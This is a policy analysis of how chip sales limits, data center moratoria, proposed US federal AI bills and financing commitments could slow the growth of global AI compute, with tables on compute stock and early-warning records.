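Limits on chip sales act quickly because most of the world's AI chips are new. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and owners retire few chips, the chips that existed a year ago make up 1/2.5, or 40%, of today's total, and the other 60% are less than a year old. At the older growth estimate of 3.3-fold, 70% would be less than a year old. The next table shows how far the stock would fall below a path of 2.5-fold growth if sales stopped or ran at half their expected level.

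| Time since the limit began | Sales stop | Sales halve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% below | 10% below |
| 6 months | 37% | 18% |
| 1 year | 60% | 30% |
| 2 years | 84% | 42% |

A ban on new chipmaking machines would have a much weaker effect, even after 2028. It would limit chip production to what existing machines can make, but AI uses only a fraction of that capacity, so AI companies could keep expanding for some time by outbidding phone and computer makers.

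A limit on data center permits or power lowers total compute only if it makes permits or power scarcer than chips. If governments stopped issuing data center permits while chips remained the scarcest input, companies would put the chips in buildings that already had permits, and total compute might not fall in 2028.

Companies also respond to a rule before it starts. A buyer who expects a limit on chip use in mid-2028 has less reason to order chips for delivery that spring, so a credible law could reduce orders a year or more before the limit starts. Warning of a sales ban has the opposite effect, because buyers hurry to buy chips before the ban starts.

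### Data center moratoria

Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* describes the order Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, which pauses state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The pause took effect immediately, but SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that it exempts applications the state had already accepted as complete. According to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*, the state can resume issuing permits once officials submit a final environmental review and its findings.

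By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers in New York. In Ohio, customers signed for less than a fifth of the original queue. If the same share of New York's requests were serious, the state's order would be delaying about 2 GW. Few of those sites could have opened before 2028, and some developers had probably filed the same project in other states, so the order is unlikely to have a visible effect on the world's compute.

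New York's legislature wanted a stricter pause. *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, from Best Law Firms, reports that a bill for a one-year moratorium passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 in June. The moratorium would apply to data centers of 20 MW or more, according to a North Dakota Legislature memo. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 2 that the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul.

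Lawmakers in 15 states have introduced bills to place moratoriums on data centers. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Built In, *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*). Cities and counties have gone further. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

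McGuireWoods counts more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions on data centers and says that they have blocked or delayed about $64 billion of projects. The $64 billion is probably out of date, because it equals the total that Data Center Watch had counted by March 2025, before most of the local moratoria. Even a much larger total would not show that compute had fallen, since a developer who loses one site can often move to a neighboring county.

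A national moratorium would be harder to avoid than a local one. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on March 25, 2026, would stop companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones from the day it became law, including at sites already under construction. The bill's definition of a data center includes server racks, so putting new chips into a finished building would probably count as an upgrade.

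The US Senate bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to provide for government approval of AI products and for sharing the gains from AI with workers, among other things, and probably no country would qualify on the first day. With American companies unable to install new chips and foreign ones unable to buy them, the bill would nearly halt worldwide sales by American chip companies. Compute, other than from chips that Chinese companies make, would then fall below its path within months, as in the second row of the January 2027 table. The construction ban would end only if Congress passed the required laws and expressly lifted it.

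Support for a national moratorium has grown since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Supporters include Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had already endorsed a federal pause (Long and Webb, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, 2026). But Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, opposes one, and President Trump wants more data centers. Sanders would also have to reintroduce the bill, because unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January.

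### Bills that would limit AI developers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

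The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican, is the only one that would directly limit the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within bounds "on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is one of the main inputs, so the office could cap the amount a lab uses for training.

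If a government capped training compute, labs could use their existing chips to serve customers instead, and compute is scarce enough that many customers would be waiting. Over time the cap would probably reduce orders for new chips, since a lab that isn't allowed to train larger models has less use for them. In Dario Amodei's simplified model of a lab's finances, half of the lab's compute goes to training.

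The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous AI development almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's stock of compute would be almost four times as large by then. The bill alone causes this delay, since an office with trained staff could limit the use of installed chips on the first day. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

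### Order books as early warning

Long lead times force companies to reveal their plans early. A regulator that combined the public records would know roughly how much compute the world could have in 2028, and would have some information about 2031.

| Record | What it shows | Warning time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine orders and reservations | New power plants | 5 to 7 years | Data centers are a minority of the buyers, and many have only reserved |
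| TSMC's capital budget | Future chip production | 2 to 3 years | The fabs can also make other chips |
| Grid connection requests | Sites and their size | 2 to 5 years | Developers file the same project several times |
| AI labs' stock market filings | Payments due for compute | 1 to 4 years | Some contracts have conditions or early exits |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | Chips on order | About a year | They don't show who will buy the chips |

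Records that cover the near future are the most reliable, because companies have paid for most of what the records list, but governments have the least time to act on them. In January 2027, a government could estimate that year's chip deliveries fairly well from Nvidia's commitments, but only a limit on sales or use would change those deliveries.

None of these records shows what a company does with its chips, or which lab has enough in one place for a large training run. Satellite images and building permits help locate the large sites. Sanders's bill would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its energy use and the financial vehicles behind it. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could show whether an exported chip had ended up somewhere else. A regulator would learn more from a lab's training plans. The SAFE AI Act would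 place government evaluators inside AI companies, and they could probably see those plans.

### Why it is hard to stop a build-out

The people who have already paid for a build-out lose money if a government stops it. Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June. A one-year halt on all of them would cost it about $12 billion at a 10% cost of capital, and any chips it held in storage would lose about a fifth of their value. Alphabet can afford that, but a developer that borrowed to build one site and has no rent coming in might default, so its lenders would oppose the halt too.

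Utilities and their customers also come to depend on the build-out. If a new rule kept a data center closed, households could end up paying for its power lines, as they could if AI demand fell. The developer's contract might even waive its minimum payments when the law changes. A town that had budgeted for the data center's property taxes would have to find the money elsewhere.

Officials have often avoided these losses by exempting existing projects. New York's order spares completed applications, AEP Ohio's tariff exempts earlier customers, and federal regulators said their new grid rules should not disrupt existing deals. An exemption makes a rule easier to adopt but delays its effect until the exempt projects have opened. It also encourages developers to file applications while a rule is still under debate.

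Companies may also ask the government to share the losses. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar said the word had muddied her point, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip fabs. In October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip fabs to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment.

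A guarantee would lead to larger orders. In the earlier estimate for Anthropic, the best order was at the 33rd percentile of its demand forecast. If the government covered 40 cents of each dollar of unneeded compute, the best order would rise to the 45th percentile. The government would also lose money whenever one of its own rules left the data centers unused, which would make it more reluctant to pass such rules.

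So far, the money that data centers bring has not won public support. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026), written for an environmental justice group, tracks state and federal bills. About 32% of the bills in its first count dealt with incentives for data centers, compared with 11% of those from the 2026 sessions. In polls that McGuireWoods cites, 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their own communities. Many of these people see higher household bills and few jobs, and towns without a data center have no tax revenue from one to lose.

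### Bargaining before the contracts

Long commitments can also give a government more bargaining power if it acts before companies sign them. A developer needs a permit and a grid connection before it can raise most of its money, and lenders want both to be secure for years. AEP Ohio used this bargaining power to get minimum payments over many years, although technology companies had backed milder terms. In March, technology companies signed voluntary pledges with the White House to build, bring or buy their own power.

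The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that governments also gain power after an investment is made. A mining company can refuse to invest, but it can't move a mine it has already dug, so the government can then demand better terms. He called this the obsolescing bargain. It applies well to the $17.5 billion spent on a one-gigawatt site's building and power plant, but less well to the $22 billion spent on chips, which the owner can ship elsewhere if it finds a building with enough power.

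A government that wants to set conditions on AI compute has the most influence over orders that companies have not placed. It is late to influence compute for 2027 and 2028, but companies have not yet ordered many of the chips for 2029 or most of the turbines for the years after 2031. Some of Anthropic's existing contracts also depend on suppliers getting permits, so a permit rule could still release Anthropic from them and leave the suppliers with the loss.

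### Relocation and on-site power

Gottheimer objects that a federal moratorium would hand AI over to China. A state's pause sends projects to other states, and a national pause on construction alone would send chips to foreign data centers. Sanders's export ban is meant to keep those chips from going abroad. It could work for American-designed chips, because American export rules already cover many chips that foreign fabs make with American technology. It would not stop China from making its own chips, so supporters of a slowdown usually want limits on chipmaking machines as well.

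Other countries might also agree to slow down. The findings in Sanders's bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. These statements commit the two men to little while no agreement is on offer.

Developers can get around a halt on grid connections, like the one in Texas, by generating their own power. Environmental permitting can block much of this, since on-site generators burn gas and usually need a permit. On-site power also takes time and money to build, so a grid halt would still delay some sites.

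### Better software

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, which is faster than the stock of chips is growing. If algorithms kept improving at this rate after a halt in chip sales, the halt would slow AI progress much less than would be expected from the hardware figures alone.

In their model, it would not continue, because compute for experiments sets the pace. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

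A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of algorithms, E is the compute for experiments, and β and λ mean the same as in the earlier formula. If E stops growing and β is 1, algorithms improve by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage. After one year they would be 2.3 times as good as at the start, compared with 3.5 times on the current trend. After three years they would be 4.8 times as good, compared with 43 times. If new ideas got harder to find more slowly, which means a lower β, progress would be faster.

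This calculation partly supports the objection, because software progress would still more than double the value of existing chips in the first year of a halt. A cap on the capabilities of new models, as in the SAFE AI Act, would limit software progress as well as hardware, but officials would need a reliable way to measure capabilities.

### Other users and stored chips

Limits on compute also affect people outside advanced AI. Sanders's bill covers any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or racks of at least 20 kW, which would include a large scientific supercomputer. A limit on sales would raise rental prices for everyone who uses AI chips, and a hospital or university would struggle to outbid an AI lab. Sastry and colleagues suggested exempting small amounts of compute for reasons like these. A limit would help other people, because AI's demand for memory has made phones more expensive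 and data centers have raised electricity bills.

If chipmakers kept producing during a pause, companies could install the stockpiled chips when it ended. For example, if companies installed nothing for a year while chipmakers made enough chips to grow installed compute 2.5-fold, warehouses would end the year with 1.5 times as many chips as data centers. Compute could then jump 2.5-fold in the time it took to install them.

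The size of the stockpile depends on how long the pause lasts. Nvidia would have to pay for much of what it had already ordered, so a pause of a few months might hardly reduce production. A longer pause would be expensive for whoever held the chips, and Nvidia would cut its orders. TSMC could then move some capacity to other products. A rule that also stopped construction would leave the owners without buildings for their stored chips, so growth would take longer to recover.

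Limits on chip use would leave the most compute ready for a sudden restart, because the chips would stay installed and officials could lift the limit overnight. A limit on chipmaking machines would have little effect before the end of 2028, but its effects would last longer. A one-year ban on deliveries would leave fabs short of about a year's worth of new machines, and ASML could make up the shortfall only as fast as its suppliers could expand.
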